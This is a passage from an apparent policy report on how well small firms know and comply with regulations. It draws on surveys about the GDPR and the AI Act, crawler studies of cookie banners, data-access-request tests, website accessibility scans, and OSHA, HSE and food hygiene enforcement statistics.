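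### Laws that firms have had longer to learn

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any firm with employees or customers. It was introduced with far more publicity than the AI Act, so if small firms learn about laws from general news, they should know this one.

*Millions of small businesses aren’t GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019), published by the information website GDPR.eu, reports a survey of 716 small-business leaders in Spain, the United Kingdom, France and Ireland a year after the GDPR took effect. About half of the respondents were not completely sure that they met two basic duties, which are to explain in plain language what they do with people's data and to have a legal basis for using it. GDPR.eu concluded that about half of small businesses were "failing" these duties, but the answers don't show that, because a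 cautious manager at a compliant firm might also be less than completely sure. Lack of effort alone can't explain the ignorance, since over half of the firms reported spending between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance.

In November 2019 the Data & Marketing Association, a British trade body, surveyed 293 managers in firms with up to 250 staff. According to Research Live's *DMA survey highlights gaps in SME GDPR knowledge and compliance*, 68% claimed a good or moderate awareness of the GDPR, but only 10% believed their firm fully complied. Most of the others thought their firm was half or three-quarters of the way there. Only 63% said the law applied to data on potential customers, and 67% to data on employees. Some firms may have held no data on potential customers, but any firm with an employee must have held payroll data. Managers also rated their colleagues' collective knowledge more highly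 than their own, although in a small firm the manager is usually the person expected to know the law.

Interviews from the same year help explain why guidance did not close these gaps. The STAR II research project interviewed representatives of 18 data protection authorities, 22 SME associations and 11 SMEs, and surveyed between 52 and 60 SME representatives online. *Data Protection Authorities and their Awareness-raising Duties under the GDPR* reports that some firms found the official guidance too general and legalistic, and that some of it arrived after the law had taken effect. One interviewee said it was written for companies with specialists, not for "people doing paperwork late at night at the kitchen table". Fewer than a third of the EU's data protection authorities offered guidance specifically for SMEs at the time.

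The two projects found different attitudes to enforcement. Some STAR II interviewees thought that fines were a problem for much larger companies and that they themselves were "below the radar". Some GDPR.eu respondents agreed, but many more gave fear of fines as their main reason for complying. One called small firms "easy targets" because they couldn't afford lawyers. The deterrence model relies on firms having some idea of the risk, but these answers suggest that small firms' ideas of it varied widely while the law was new.

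Health and safety law has a much longer record. The central duty in a 1989 EU directive is for employers to assess the risks in their workplaces. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, tracks this in ESENER, a survey of tens of thousands of workplaces with five or more staff. In 2014, 25 years after the directive, respondents at about three-quarters of workplaces said that they regularly carried out risk assessments, and the share was about the same in 2019. In both years, it ranged from roughly seven in ten of the smallest workplaces to well over nine in ten of those with 250 or more staff.

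Digital accessibility would be a useful comparison, because the European Accessibility Act has covered online shops and many other consumer services only since June 2025. But there seems to be no good representative survey of what small firms know about the Act. Microenterprises that provide services are exempt, so such a survey would also have to measure whether firms know if the Act applies to them.

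### How far to trust the answers

The GDPR.eu survey included an unusually direct test of whether firms overstate what they do. About two-thirds of respondents said they used end-to-end encrypted email, which only the sender and the recipient can read. When asked to name the service, about 9% of that group could, so the confirmed share was about 6% of all respondents. Others named Dropbox, Mailchimp or "VPN", and seven Irish respondents named Reddit as their encrypted cloud storage. Some who couldn't name a service may have had one, perhaps set up by an IT contractor, but most of the original answers were very weak evidence of what the firms did.

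The website's owner, Proton, sells end-to-end encrypted email, so it had a commercial reason to ask this question and publicise a poor result, but the follow-up is just as revealing. Xynics, a data consultancy that sells help with compliance, was a partner in the British survey. Bitkom, which represents companies that want lighter AI rules, reported that 93% of the firms that felt affected expected the act to require a lot of work. Sponsors like these influence which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline, and a lobby group or a consultancy gains little from reporting that small firms find a law easy.

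Answers can also differ within a single questionnaire. *AI Economy in Ireland 2026*, a Trinity College Dublin project with Microsoft Ireland, surveyed senior leaders at 250 organisations, 63% of which had fewer than 250 staff. When asked directly about the state of their AI policy, 44% (109 organisations) said they had a formal one, but only 25% (62) ticked a formal policy on a list of the kinds of AI oversight they had in place. Respondents may have skipped through the list, or they may have answered "yes" to the direct question because it was the easy answer.

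When asked directly, 45% of organisations with fewer than 250 staff claimed a formal policy, against 49% of larger ones, a surprisingly small difference. If the smaller organisations overclaimed at the average rate, their true figure would be about 26%. That is close to the 23% of German firms that told Bitkom they had rules for using generative AI, though the questions differ and the match may be a coincidence.

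Employees report less AI training than firms do. While 54% of German firms said they trained at least some staff in AI, only 26% of the 513 working people Bitkom surveyed said their employer offered such training, and 70% said it did not. Part of the gap arises even if both groups answer truthfully. If a firm of 50 trains two specialists, it counts as a firm that trains, but the other 48 employees may accurately say they were offered nothing. The worker survey also included people at firms with fewer than 20 staff. However, workers at large employers, which are more likely to train somebody, should have raised the workers' figure. Labour inspectors checking the literacy duty would benefit from asking staff.

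Surveys are likely to miss the firms that know least about a law, because a firm that has never heard of it has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. ENISA warned that its volunteers were probably more engaged than SMEs in general. Their other answers support this, since more than half claimed to have worked towards ISO 27001, a demanding information security standard that few small firms attempt. Respondents to the STAR II survey also seem to have been engaged, as about 80% had consulted official data protection guidance within the previous six months.

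The AI Chamber's figures have a similar problem. More than 75% of the SMEs it surveyed said they used AI, and the share in Romania was close to that. Eurostat put the figure for Romanian firms with 10 or more staff at about 5% in 2025. The definitions differ, so an owner who occasionally asks a chatbot for a translation may say yes to one survey and no to the other. But a gap this wide suggests that the AI Chamber's survey attracted firms interested in AI. This is partly an advantage for estimating awareness among deployers rather than all firms, but it also means the 39% familiar with the AI Act is more likely to be too high than too low.

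Telephone surveys that draw firms from a register, as the German agency's did, reduce this bias but don't remove it. The agency's contractor started with 8,036 addresses and completed 808 interviews. It then weighted the answers by industry and size, which corrects for too many large firms in the sample but not for the greater willingness of curious firms to take part.

### Firms that believe they comply

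Better sampling would not help with owners who break a rule without realising it. Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp (2005) studied such owners in *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses*, which draws on interviews with small food businesses in the United Kingdom. Food law there combined detailed instructions with a broader duty to identify and control hazards. Under the broader duty, owners were expected to read the law, compare it with what happened in their kitchens and fix any shortfall.

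Few owners worked like that. Many believed that they complied, by which they meant that they had done whatever the inspector asked for on the last visit. If the inspector had raised no objection, they assumed nothing was wrong. They waited for the inspector to tell them what the law required, and were not hiding breaches or weighing up the fine.

In the 2014 ESENER survey, respondents whose workplaces did no risk assessments most often said this was because they already knew the hazards (83%) or had no major problems (80%). An assessment is partly meant to find hazards that nobody has noticed, so an employer can't know in advance that it would find none. But these reasons seem sensible to the employers, and many would describe their workplaces as safe and lawful.

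Inspectors at least visited food businesses. If an AI authority contacts one small deployer in 1,000 each year, nearly all the others will still hear no objections, and owners who reason like those Fairman and Yapp studied will take this as a sign that they comply. This reasoning most affects open-ended duties such as competent human oversight, because managers have no practice in judging whether they meet them and are strongly tempted to decide that they do. Claims of compliance with such duties are therefore weaker evidence than claims about posted notices.

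Surveys and interviews overstate compliance when firms exaggerate it, don't recognise their own breaches, or volunteer to take part. Firms are more credible when they admit to falling short. For example, only 3% of Dutch entrepreneurs claim to be preparing for a law, and there is little reason to suspect that many others are.

### A range for awareness

None of these surveys measured whether deployers know that the AI Act applies to them at all. The ranges below are judgments about how many EU deployers know this in 2026.

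| Staff | Deployers that know the act applies to them |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 10–30% |
| 10–49 | 25–50% |
| 50–249 | 40–70% |

The estimate for microenterprises starts from the 22% of smaller Dutch firms that expected an impact. Deployers probably know more than firms without AI, and KVK found that entrepreneurs familiar with the act were more likely to see AI as strategically important. But a firm can expect an impact without knowing about a duty, since a manager might only expect software prices to rise. For small firms, the Dutch figure of 44% covers all firms with more than 10 staff, so it is too high for those near the bottom of that range. The estimate for medium-sized firms uses the German ceiling of 64% as a guide, and some of these firms will do better than the average for all firms with 20 or more staff.

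Weighting the ranges by the rough numbers of deployers given earlier (1.4 million with fewer than 10 staff, 210,000 small and 65,000 medium-sized) gives an overall awareness of 13 to 34%. Microenterprises dominate this result. Their count is only illustrative, but they would be the majority under any realistic figure. Knowledge of a particular duty must be rarer than general awareness. Among Dutch entrepreneurs, 7% are well informed, as are at most 23% of those using AI tools, so 5 to 20% is a reasonable range for the share of deployers that could say roughly what the act requires of them.

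Awareness of the AI Act should grow over time, though probably not to the level of the GDPR. Eighteen months after the GDPR took effect, 68% of British managers claimed a moderate or good awareness of it. That figure is closer to an upper limit for the AI Act than a likely outcome, because the GDPR covered nearly every firm and received enormous publicity, and the managers rated their own awareness. A comparable point for the AI Act's high-risk duties would be mid-2029. By then, 25 to 60% of small deployers might know that the act applies to them. The record on risk assessments suggests that awareness could then level off well before it reaches every firm, with the smallest firms the least aware.

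Firms' knowledge can also go out of date when the law changes. In 2025 KVK told entrepreneurs that the AI Act would apply in full from 2026, which was broadly the timetable then. The Digital Omnibus has since changed the date for the high-risk duties and the content of the one duty that already applies to every deployer, so a manager who learned the rules in 2025 and hasn't checked again is out of date on both.

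## What outside checks of websites and data requests find

Researchers can also check what firms do without surveying them. They use software to visit thousands of websites and record what each one does, or they write to a firm as a customer and see how it responds. A manager's mistaken belief that the firm complies can't affect the result, and firms that have never heard of a law can't drop out by ignoring a questionnaire. But an outsider can see only some of what a firm does, and most studies start from lists of popular websites, where small firms are probably rare.

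### How a crawler tests cookie consent

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep a login or shopping cart working, while others let analytics and advertising companies track the visitor. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site stores or reads anything that isn't strictly necessary for the service, and the GDPR defines valid consent. A site must therefore ask before it sets tracking cookies, explain what they are for, and make refusing as easy as accepting. It can't treat silence or a pre-ticked box as agreement. These rules also apply to small firms, such as a furniture maker that puts tracking cookies on its website.

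For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) ran a program over the 10,000 most visited sites in the UK in September 2019. It examined the consent pop-ups on 680 sites that used one of the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, no optional box was pre-ticked, and refusing was as easy as accepting. The program did not check which cookies the sites set.

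Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked websites' cookie notices and the cookies the sites set. Their crawler successfully visited 85,443 of the 97,090 sites they selected as the most popular in 15 countries. On each site, it looked for a cookie notice, opened the settings and classified the buttons as "accept", "reject", "close" or "save". It then tried each available button on a fresh visit, and made one more visit without touching the notice. On each of these visits, it browsed a few pages and collected the cookies, which a second model sorted by purpose. The crawler counted a site as tracking only if it found at least two analytics or advertising cookies, so that a single misclassified cookie would not be enough.

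| What the crawler found | Sites tested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking cookies but no notice | 64,828 with tracking cookies | 32% |
| An "accept" button but no "reject" button | 33,431 with an "accept" button | 57% |
| Tracking cookies after the visitor clicked "reject" | 16,231 with a "reject" button | 65% |
| Tracking cookies before the visitor made any choice | 48,843 with a notice | 73% |
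| Tracking cookies whose purpose the notice didn't initially declare | 48,843 with a notice | 26% |

About 72% of the sites had at least one potential violation. Most of the other 28% had nothing to ask consent for, because about 24% of all sites set no detectable tracking cookies. Among the sites that tracked visitors, about 95% had at least one potential violation (72.2% of 85,443, divided by 64,828).

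Bouhoula and colleagues also checked 500 sites by hand. When the crawler reported that a site ignored a refusal, it was right 91% of the time, but it found only 63% of such cases. Its reports of missing notices were wrong 22% of the time, so the true share of tracking sites without a notice is nearer 25% than 32%. An authority would have to confirm each violation before issuing a fine.

Later work shows that the visible part of compliance has improved. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries and followed 2,479 that had a detectable banner throughout. The share of these offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% in September 2018 to 31% six years later. The archives miss many banners and the study's tool overlooks some buttons, so the upward trend is more reliable than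 the percentages themselves.

By 2024, the share of cookie banners with a "reject" option ranged from 14% in Lithuania to 61% in Denmark. Across 23 countries, compliance correlated with the number of cookie cases the country's authority had handled (r = 0.42) and more strongly with whether it had published guidance (r = 0.62). This is weak support for the idea that firms mainly need to be told the rules. Countries that publish guidance may differ in other ways, and several, including Germany and Austria, published theirs only in 2022 or 2023, after most of the period had passed.

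### Different tests of the same rule

The share of sites found to comply depends heavily on what researchers count as compliance. For *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), Grossman, Smith and colleagues visited 2,579 popular and randomly chosen sites in December 2024 and sorted their cookie banners by hand. On EU and UK sites viewed from France, 95% of the banners gave visitors some way to opt out. Only 61% had "accept" and "reject" buttons on the first page, and 45% had a fully compliant design, which also lets visitors choose between purposes. Another 17% were probably compliant, but the law on their designs was unclear.

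Even a compliant banner can steer people. Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model to measure how strongly each button draws the eye, and found that 38% of the compliant banners in their whole sample favoured the "accept" button. They worked from screenshots, so they didn't test whether "reject" had any effect. If these sites ignored refusals as often as those in the 2024 crawl, about 16% of the banners would have both a compliant design and a "reject" button that works (35% of 45%).

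Findings can differ even more widely between studies of the same violation. Matte and colleagues examined sites that use the advertising industry's shared consent framework and found that 10% registered consent before the visitor had made a choice. Bouhoula and colleagues tested sites with the same framework and found that 86% set tracking cookies before any choice. The samples and dates differed, and so did the evidence. Matte and colleagues checked the choice that each site recorded, while Bouhoula and colleagues checked for tracking cookies, which a site can set even when it correctly records a "no".

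Something similar happens in California, where people have a legal right to opt out of the sale of their data. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, crawled 7,896 leading websites and found that 83% of the advertisers on them never received the standard record of the visitor's choice. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced how much advertising content loaded, and visitors who opted out would have had no reason to suspect this.

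Researchers could also disagree about how to measure compliance with the Colorado notice to job applicants. The reported compliance rate could be the share of employers that post any notice, the share whose notice contains everything the act requires, or the share that show the notice before the software scores anyone.

### Popular sites and the rest

To see whether less popular sites behave differently, Bouhoula and colleagues crawled another 20,000 from further down the national rankings.

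| Popularity rank within the country | Tracks without a notice | "Accept" but no "reject" | Tracks after "reject" | Tracks before any choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 24% | 55% | 70% | 76% |
| To 10,000 | 34% | 58% | 64% | 73% |
| To 100,000 | 49% | 64% | 56% | 70% |
| To 500,000 | 56% | 64% | 57% | 68% |

The first column covers sites with tracking cookies, and the others cover only sites that have a notice or the relevant button. Less popular sites are more than twice as likely to have no notice, while popular sites are more likely to ignore a refusal. When sites without a notice are included, the difference in tracking nearly disappears. At least 82% of tracking sites in the top 1,000 set cookies before the visitor had made any choice (the 24.4% with no notice, plus 75.7% of the rest), compared with at least 86% in the lowest group.

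The deterrence model predicts that firms will meet visible duties and neglect hidden ones. The popular sites fit this fairly well, since most post a consent notice and most then ignore the visitor's answer. More than half of the least popular tracking sites don't post a notice, which is closer to what we would expect if their owners didn't know the rules. But Grossman and colleagues point out that sites with few visitors are more likely to escape enforcement, so their owners also have less to fear. Posting a notice can also reduce a site's revenue, because visitors who refuse tracking are worth less to advertisers. The pattern therefore doesn't settle whether deterrence or ignorance is the right explanation.

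Pressure from a regulator can get more of the most popular websites to comply. The ICO (2025), the UK's data protection authority, assessed the country's 200 most popular sites and raised concerns with 134 of them. It then extended the work to the top 1,000. By December 2025, the ICO reported, 415 had passed its tests without intervention and another 564 had passed after it contacted them. Most needed only a letter or an investigation, and 17 received a preliminary enforcement notice. The remaining 21 were still failing. The 42% that passed without intervention is far above what the 2024 crawl would suggest, partly because the ICO tested only advertising cookies and left out analytics.

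A 30-person furniture maker's website may be too obscure to appear in any of these rankings. Popularity is also an imperfect guide to size, because a large manufacturer's site may get fewer visitors than a small publisher's. Still, the share of tracking sites without a notice rises at every step down the ranking, so it is reasonable to expect that at least half of small firms that track visitors post no notice. Many small firms probably don't track anyone, and Grossman and colleagues give this as one reason less popular sites show fewer banners. A missing banner on a small firm's site is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than one on a newspaper's.

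### Requests for personal data

The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the data a firm holds about them, normally within a month. Researchers test compliance by sending firms such requests. A request can reveal more than a website crawl because the firm's staff, or a system it has set up, must find the data, check who is asking and send a reply.

The largest of these studies, *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), covered 341 organisations, nearly all of them leaders in their category. It was impossible to obtain the data from 36% of them. Of those that handled the request, 89% met the legal deadline and the average wait was 16 days, but almost half had flaws in how they identified the requester or sent the data, which could expose personal data to others.

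The compliance rate depends on what counts as compliance. About 64% of the organisations delivered data. If 89% of these were on time, 57% delivered by the deadline. If half of those had security flaws, fewer than 30% replied both on time and securely. Even this last figure doesn't measure whether the data were complete or whether an ordinary person could understand them. Many organisations sent files that were hard to interpret, with no explanation.

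*Let My Data Go* (2026) reports response rates of between 55% and 93% in earlier studies of popular websites and businesses. More than 40% of registered data brokers, whose business is trading in personal data, did not respond to access requests. A refusal can be lawful. In one study, the researchers offered only an IP address as proof of identity, and every company refused because it couldn't verify who was asking.

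App developers are probably the closest of these groups to small deployers, since many apps come from tiny teams. *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023) reports that 19% of 109 Android app developers never responded to data requests made under California law. Many of those who responded left out types of data that their apps had collected. The paper also reviews earlier tests in Europe. In one, most of 38 businesses failed to disclose all the relevant data, and in another, 58% of 36 organisations responded late.

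Very little of this research concerns ordinary small firms. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025), which tested seven services including Google, Amazon and WhatsApp, describes research on access requests as still rare. Large services can build a download button, while a small employer has to search its email and payroll files by hand. *Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023) found that some websites still compiled the data manually five years after the GDPR took effect, and that these sites took longer to reply. A small firm usually holds less data, though, and may get no requests for years, so it can be out of compliance because it has no working procedure, even if it has never failed to answer a request.

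### Accessibility scans

Researchers can test accessibility against a more detailed standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which set out what a page needs so that disabled people can use it. For example, text must contrast enough with its background, and images need a written description that screen-reading software can read aloud. Many accessibility laws refer to levels A and AA of the guidelines.

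Each year WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, runs an automated checker on the home pages of the top million websites (WebAIM, 2025). In 2019 it found failures on 97.8% of them. The share fell slowly to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026 (Ott, 2026, *This, Still Not for Everyone*). The average number of errors per page also rose, from 51 to 56.1 (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*). These aren't compliance rates for any particular law, because many of the million sites aren't covered by any accessibility law.

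Six types of error make up 96% of everything the checker detects, and they have barely changed since the series began. In the 2025 scan they were:

| Error | Share of home pages, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79% |
| Images without a text description | 56% |
| Form fields without a label | 48% |
| Empty links | 45% |
| Empty buttons | 30% |
| No language set for the page | 16% |

Several of these errors are easy and inexpensive to fix. Setting the page's language takes one short piece of code, and darkening text takes almost no work unless it affects the brand colours. Effort or expense alone can't easily explain why the errors persist, which suggests that many site owners don't know about them or don't think about them.

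The test is also strict, because a single detected error is enough for a page to fail. In 2025 only 5.2% of home pages had no detected errors, but 23% had five or fewer and 34% had ten or fewer. A disabled visitor might manage well on a page with two minor errors but be unable to use a page whose only error is an unlabelled payment field.

Even a page with no detected errors may break the guidelines, because software can recognise only some barriers. It can tell that an image has a description but usually can't judge whether the description is right. WebAIM could detect only obviously bad descriptions, such as a file name or the word "image", and it found these or similar faults in 13% of the images that had descriptions. A person generally has to check whether someone can complete a purchase with a keyboard alone. The share of pages that fully conform must therefore be lower than the share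 with no detected errors.

Popular home pages are more complex. In 2025 the top 100,000 had an average of 1,465 elements, such as links, images and blocks of text, compared with 1,014 for the lowest-ranked 100,000. A small firm's simpler page has fewer places for errors. WCAG Repair's *Web Accessibility Statistics 2026* (2026), a vendor's scan of 2.65 million domains, found that 88% failed at least one automated check. That is lower than WebAIM's figure, though the great majority of sites failed in both scans. The lower rate could reflect simpler pages further down the ranking, but the vendor used different checks, so the gap may have nothing to do with popularity.

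The tools a firm uses to build its website may matter more than the firm's size. WebAIM's 2025 scan found an average of 28 errors on home pages made with Webflow, a website builder, and 76 on those made with WooCommerce, which is software for online shops. Shops have busier pages than other sites, so the software isn't necessarily the cause of the difference. But a firm that rents a template also gets many of the template's faults, and the owner may never have looked for them.

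Human testers have examined public bodies' websites more closely. The UK's accessibility regulations for the public sector, which grew out of an EU directive, require each body to make its website accessible and publish a statement listing any known problems. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers January 2022 to September 2024. Simplified tests, which combine software with some manual checks on a few pages, found no issues on 10 of 1,151 websites. Detailed tests against the full standard found issues on all 52 websites tested.

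The statements are a useful precedent for AI notices because both are short texts that a body posts online, often from a template. When first tested, 85% of the websites and apps had a statement, but only 8% of the statements in the simplified tests and 4% in the detailed tests met all the requirements. Counting statements alone would therefore have overstated compliance about ten times. Many statements left out compulsory wording or didn't mention problems that the testers found. Some bodies had pasted in the official sample without replacing the placeholder text.

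The monitors then sent each body a report and normally gave it 12 weeks to fix the problems. By the end of the process, the bodies in 68% of completed cases had fixed the problems or had a short-term plan to do so, and 65% of the statements in the simplified tests were compliant. But of 23 sites that had satisfied the monitors in 2020 or 2021 and were retested the same way, 6 ended the second round with a recommendation to consider enforcement. The Government Digital Service observed that knowledge of the rules can disappear when staff leave. A firm where one manager handles compliance could lose that knowledge through a single resignation.

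These public bodies had advantages that small AI deployers lack: an explicit duty, a free template, and monitoring by the Government Digital Service, which believes it tested most of their main websites between 2020 and 2024. Nearly all still failed when first tested. Of the 276 organisations that answered the service's feedback survey, 53% named lack of awareness as a barrier and 53% named funding. If bodies like these rarely meet a detailed technical standard unprompted, small firms are unlikely to do better with equally detailed duties.

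### Which AI duties outsiders can see

Some of the duties in AI laws are as visible as a cookie banner, while others leave no trace outside the firm.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice about hiring software (Colorado) | Whether the employer has posted one | Whether an employer without a notice uses such software |
| Label on a deepfake or on certain AI-written text (EU) | Whether there is a label | Whether unlabelled material came from AI, or an editor's review exempts the text |
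| Explanation after a rejection (Colorado) | Whether the applicant receives it within 30 days | Whether it describes the software's part accurately |
| Human review on request (Colorado) | Whether the applicant gets an answer | Whether the reviewer reconsidered the decision |
| Human oversight and monitoring (EU) | Almost nothing | Whether anyone competent does them |
| Logs and records (EU and Colorado) | Nothing | Whether they exist and are complete |
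| Staff AI literacy (EU) | Almost nothing | What the firm did, and what staff know |

A crawler could check whether the chat window on a shop's website tells visitors they are talking to a machine. But a missing message would usually be evidence against the chatbot's provider, not the shop, because EU law places that duty on the provider. Posted documents are easier to attribute, and researchers have already searched employers' websites for the audits of hiring software that New York City requires.

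For the first row of the table, researchers can easily count the notices but not the firms that should have posted one. Cookie researchers mostly avoid this problem because their crawlers can detect both the tracking cookie that creates the duty and the absence of a notice. With hiring software, a crawler would find thousands of careers pages without a notice but could not tell which employers rank applicants with AI. An application form often runs on a vendor's web address, which shows which product the employer uses but not whether the employer has switched the ranking on.

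Privacy researchers face a milder version of this problem in California, where the privacy act applies only to businesses that meet thresholds such as $25 million in yearly revenue. Aziz and Wilson studied only the 10,000 most popular domains, partly because the law is more likely to apply to them. That choice is sensible for a study of online advertising, but in a study of AI deployers it would leave out almost the whole long tail.

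Tests modelled on access requests could reach further. A researcher could apply for jobs in Colorado under invented names, wait for the rejections and record whether an explanation followed. But each application would take up a small employer's time, and an employer with five vacancies a year offers few chances for testing. If no explanation arrived, the researcher wouldn't know whether AI software had played any part in the decision.

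None of these methods can check oversight or logs. Staff may know what happens inside the firm, but otherwise only an authority or court that can demand records will find out, and it has to ask before the firm deletes them. The AI Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months, so if a rejected applicant complains a year later, the firm may already have lawfully deleted them, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

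## Enforcement records: inspections, fines and lawsuits

Authorities count their inspections and fines, and lawyers count lawsuits, so it is easier to estimate how many businesses enforcement reaches than how many know about or comply with the rules. For each of five regimes, the table shows a recent yearly count of inspections, fines or lawsuits, divided by the rough number of businesses or workplaces the law covers. The last column shows how long it would take to reach each of them once at that pace.

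| Regime | Reached in a year | Covered | Reach | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food hygiene, UK except Scotland, 2025/26 | 125,000 checks | 590,000 premises | 21% | 5 years |
| Workplace safety, Britain, 2025/26 | 14,927 inspections | 1.4 million employers | 1.1% | 94 years |
| Workplace safety, US, 2025 | 68,618 inspections | 12 million workplaces | 0.6% | 175 years |
| Website accessibility, US, 2024 | 4,200 lawsuits | 6 million employers | 0.07% | 1,400 years |
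| Data protection, EU, 2025 | 2,161 fines | 30 million businesses | 0.007% | 14,000 years |

Fines are rarer than inspections everywhere, so part of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from what each row counts. A firm inspected twice also counts twice, which makes reach look slightly higher than it is.

### Workplace safety in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces in about half of the states, and the other states run their own programmes with its approval. According to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, federal inspectors made 30,283 inspections in the year to September 2025 and state inspectors made 38,335.

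The number of workplaces is less certain. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, uses 12 million in its 2026 report, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The Labor Department's inspector general put the number at 11.6 million, as quoted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives "more than 8 million". Even if the number is 8 million, inspections reach only 0.9% of workplaces.

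The AFL-CIO calculates that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace under its own jurisdiction once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. There are now 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors, or one for about every 7,300 workplaces. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* gives the federation's ratio as 5.0 inspectors per million workers, the lowest in at least 45 years. The AFL-CIO campaigns for more inspectors, but the government's own figures also show a decline. Federal inspections fell by 13% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and OSHA's target for the year to September 2026 was only 20,855. If OSHA only met that target, visiting each workplace once would take about 277 years (191 × 30,283 ÷ 20,855).

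The reach of enforcement can therefore change considerably under a new government, even if the law stays the same. Sullivan and O'Brien (2026), in *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025*, reported a 20% fall in federal inspections over six months, based on internal data released by Senator Elizabeth Warren. FastDOL (2026), a private data firm, found a smaller fall of 13.5% between April and September, and a rise of 5.3% in the states that run their own programmes.

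Employers also differ widely from the 191-year average. More than half of the federal inspections in 2025 were in construction. If we roughly assume that construction accounts for about a tenth of workplaces, an employer outside construction had about a 0.28% chance of an inspection that year. Many inspections follow a complaint, an accident or a referral. FastDOL found that the share OSHA plans without such a trigger fell from 45% to 40% after October 2025. A furniture workshop with sawdust and power tools might still get a planned visit, but its office probably wouldn't.

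OSHA reaches more employers if contact by phone or letter counts. In 2025 it handled 24,162 cases informally by phone and fax. It also handled 9,334 severe injury reports through "rapid response investigations", in which the employer typically looks into the incident and reports back. If none of these overlap with each other or with the inspections, federal reach roughly doubles, to 1.1%. But all of this extra contact starts with a complaint or an injury report. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, so an AI authority would have fewer complaints and reports to act on.

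Some very small employers are almost exempt from routine inspection. Through a condition on OSHA's budget, Congress bars the agency from spending money on enforcement against employers with 10 or fewer staff in industries whose rate of serious injuries is below the national average. OSHA may still offer them advice and training, respond to employees' complaints, and act on imminent dangers, health hazards and accidents that kill a worker or put two or more in hospital. After a complaint, it can fine such an employer only for wilful violations or for those the employer fails to fix in reasonable time. OSHA can't spend any money enforcing its rules on farms with 10 or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp.

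Congress has removed most inspections of these employers but left their legal duties in place, so a small accountancy firm must follow rules that OSHA will probably never check unless somebody complains. The budget condition is at least based on each industry's risk of injury. Nobody has comparable figures for harm from AI, and a physically safe office that uses ranking software could cause more of that harm than a factory that doesn't.

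OSHA's penalties are modest. The average for a serious violation was $4,678 in 2025, and $2,720 in the states with their own programmes. An employer with one serious violation that any federal inspector would spot therefore faced an expected penalty of about $24 a year (4,678 ÷ 191). Employers spend more on safety than the deterrence model would predict from so small a penalty, because they have other reasons to, such as insurance premiums, compensation claims and not wanting to see anyone hurt. A firm that ignores its AI duties has fewer such reasons to change.

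### Britain's Health and Safety Executive

Britain's main inspectorate, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), made 14,927 inspections in the year to March 2026, against a target of 14,000 (HSE, 2026). The figure is provisional and leaves out a separate programme for major hazards such as chemical plants and offshore platforms. The UK had about 1.4 million businesses with employees at the start of 2025, according to government statistics in SME Web's *Total number of UK businesses rises, driven by increase in sole traders*. Dividing the inspections by that number gives the 1.1% in the table.

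That figure is probably too low for the firms HSE is responsible for. The 1.4 million includes employers in Northern Ireland, which has its own inspectorate, and many shops, offices and restaurants that local councils inspect instead. If HSE were responsible for half of the employers, the figure would be 2.1%. Counting all 5.7 million businesses, including the 4.3 million that employ nobody apart from their owners, gives 0.26%. HSE also had about 5,500 accident investigations due for completion during the year. Adding those to the inspections raises the figure from 1.1% to 1.5% of employers.

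Far fewer firms face serious penalties. Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) lists 250 prosecutions over the latest 12 months, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines. That is one prosecution for every 5,600 employers, and an average fine of roughly £157,000 per conviction. HSE's usual formal response is a notice, which orders the firm to fix a problem or stop a dangerous activity. HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) records over 4,400 notices and 246 prosecutions for the previous year, or about 18 notices for each prosecution. This ratio fits Ayres and Braithwaite's model, in which regulators use mild measures often and severe ones rarely, but it applies only to the 1% or so of employers that HSE inspects.

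Inspection counts are also a poor measure of thoroughness. HSE had fallen behind its plan by December 2025 and then did 36% of the year's inspections in the last three months. The extra visits may have been just as careful, but a target for the number of visits gives inspectors a reason to choose quick ones. OSHA tries to correct for this with an index that gives complex inspections more weight. In 2025 it missed its target for the number of inspections but beat its index target by 39%. An AI authority with a target for the number of inspections would be tempted to check posted notices, which takes minutes, instead of checking human oversight.

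### Why food hygiene is different

Food businesses in the UK have to register with their local council, which then visits them on a schedule. The council gives most of those that serve the public a rating from 0 to 5, where 3 means "generally satisfactory" and 5 means "very good". *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026), a report to the board of the Food Standards Agency on England, Wales and Northern Ireland, shows that 97% of rated businesses have a 3 or better and 78% have a 5. Most of them are small firms, yet their record is much better than the records for cookie banners and accessible websites.

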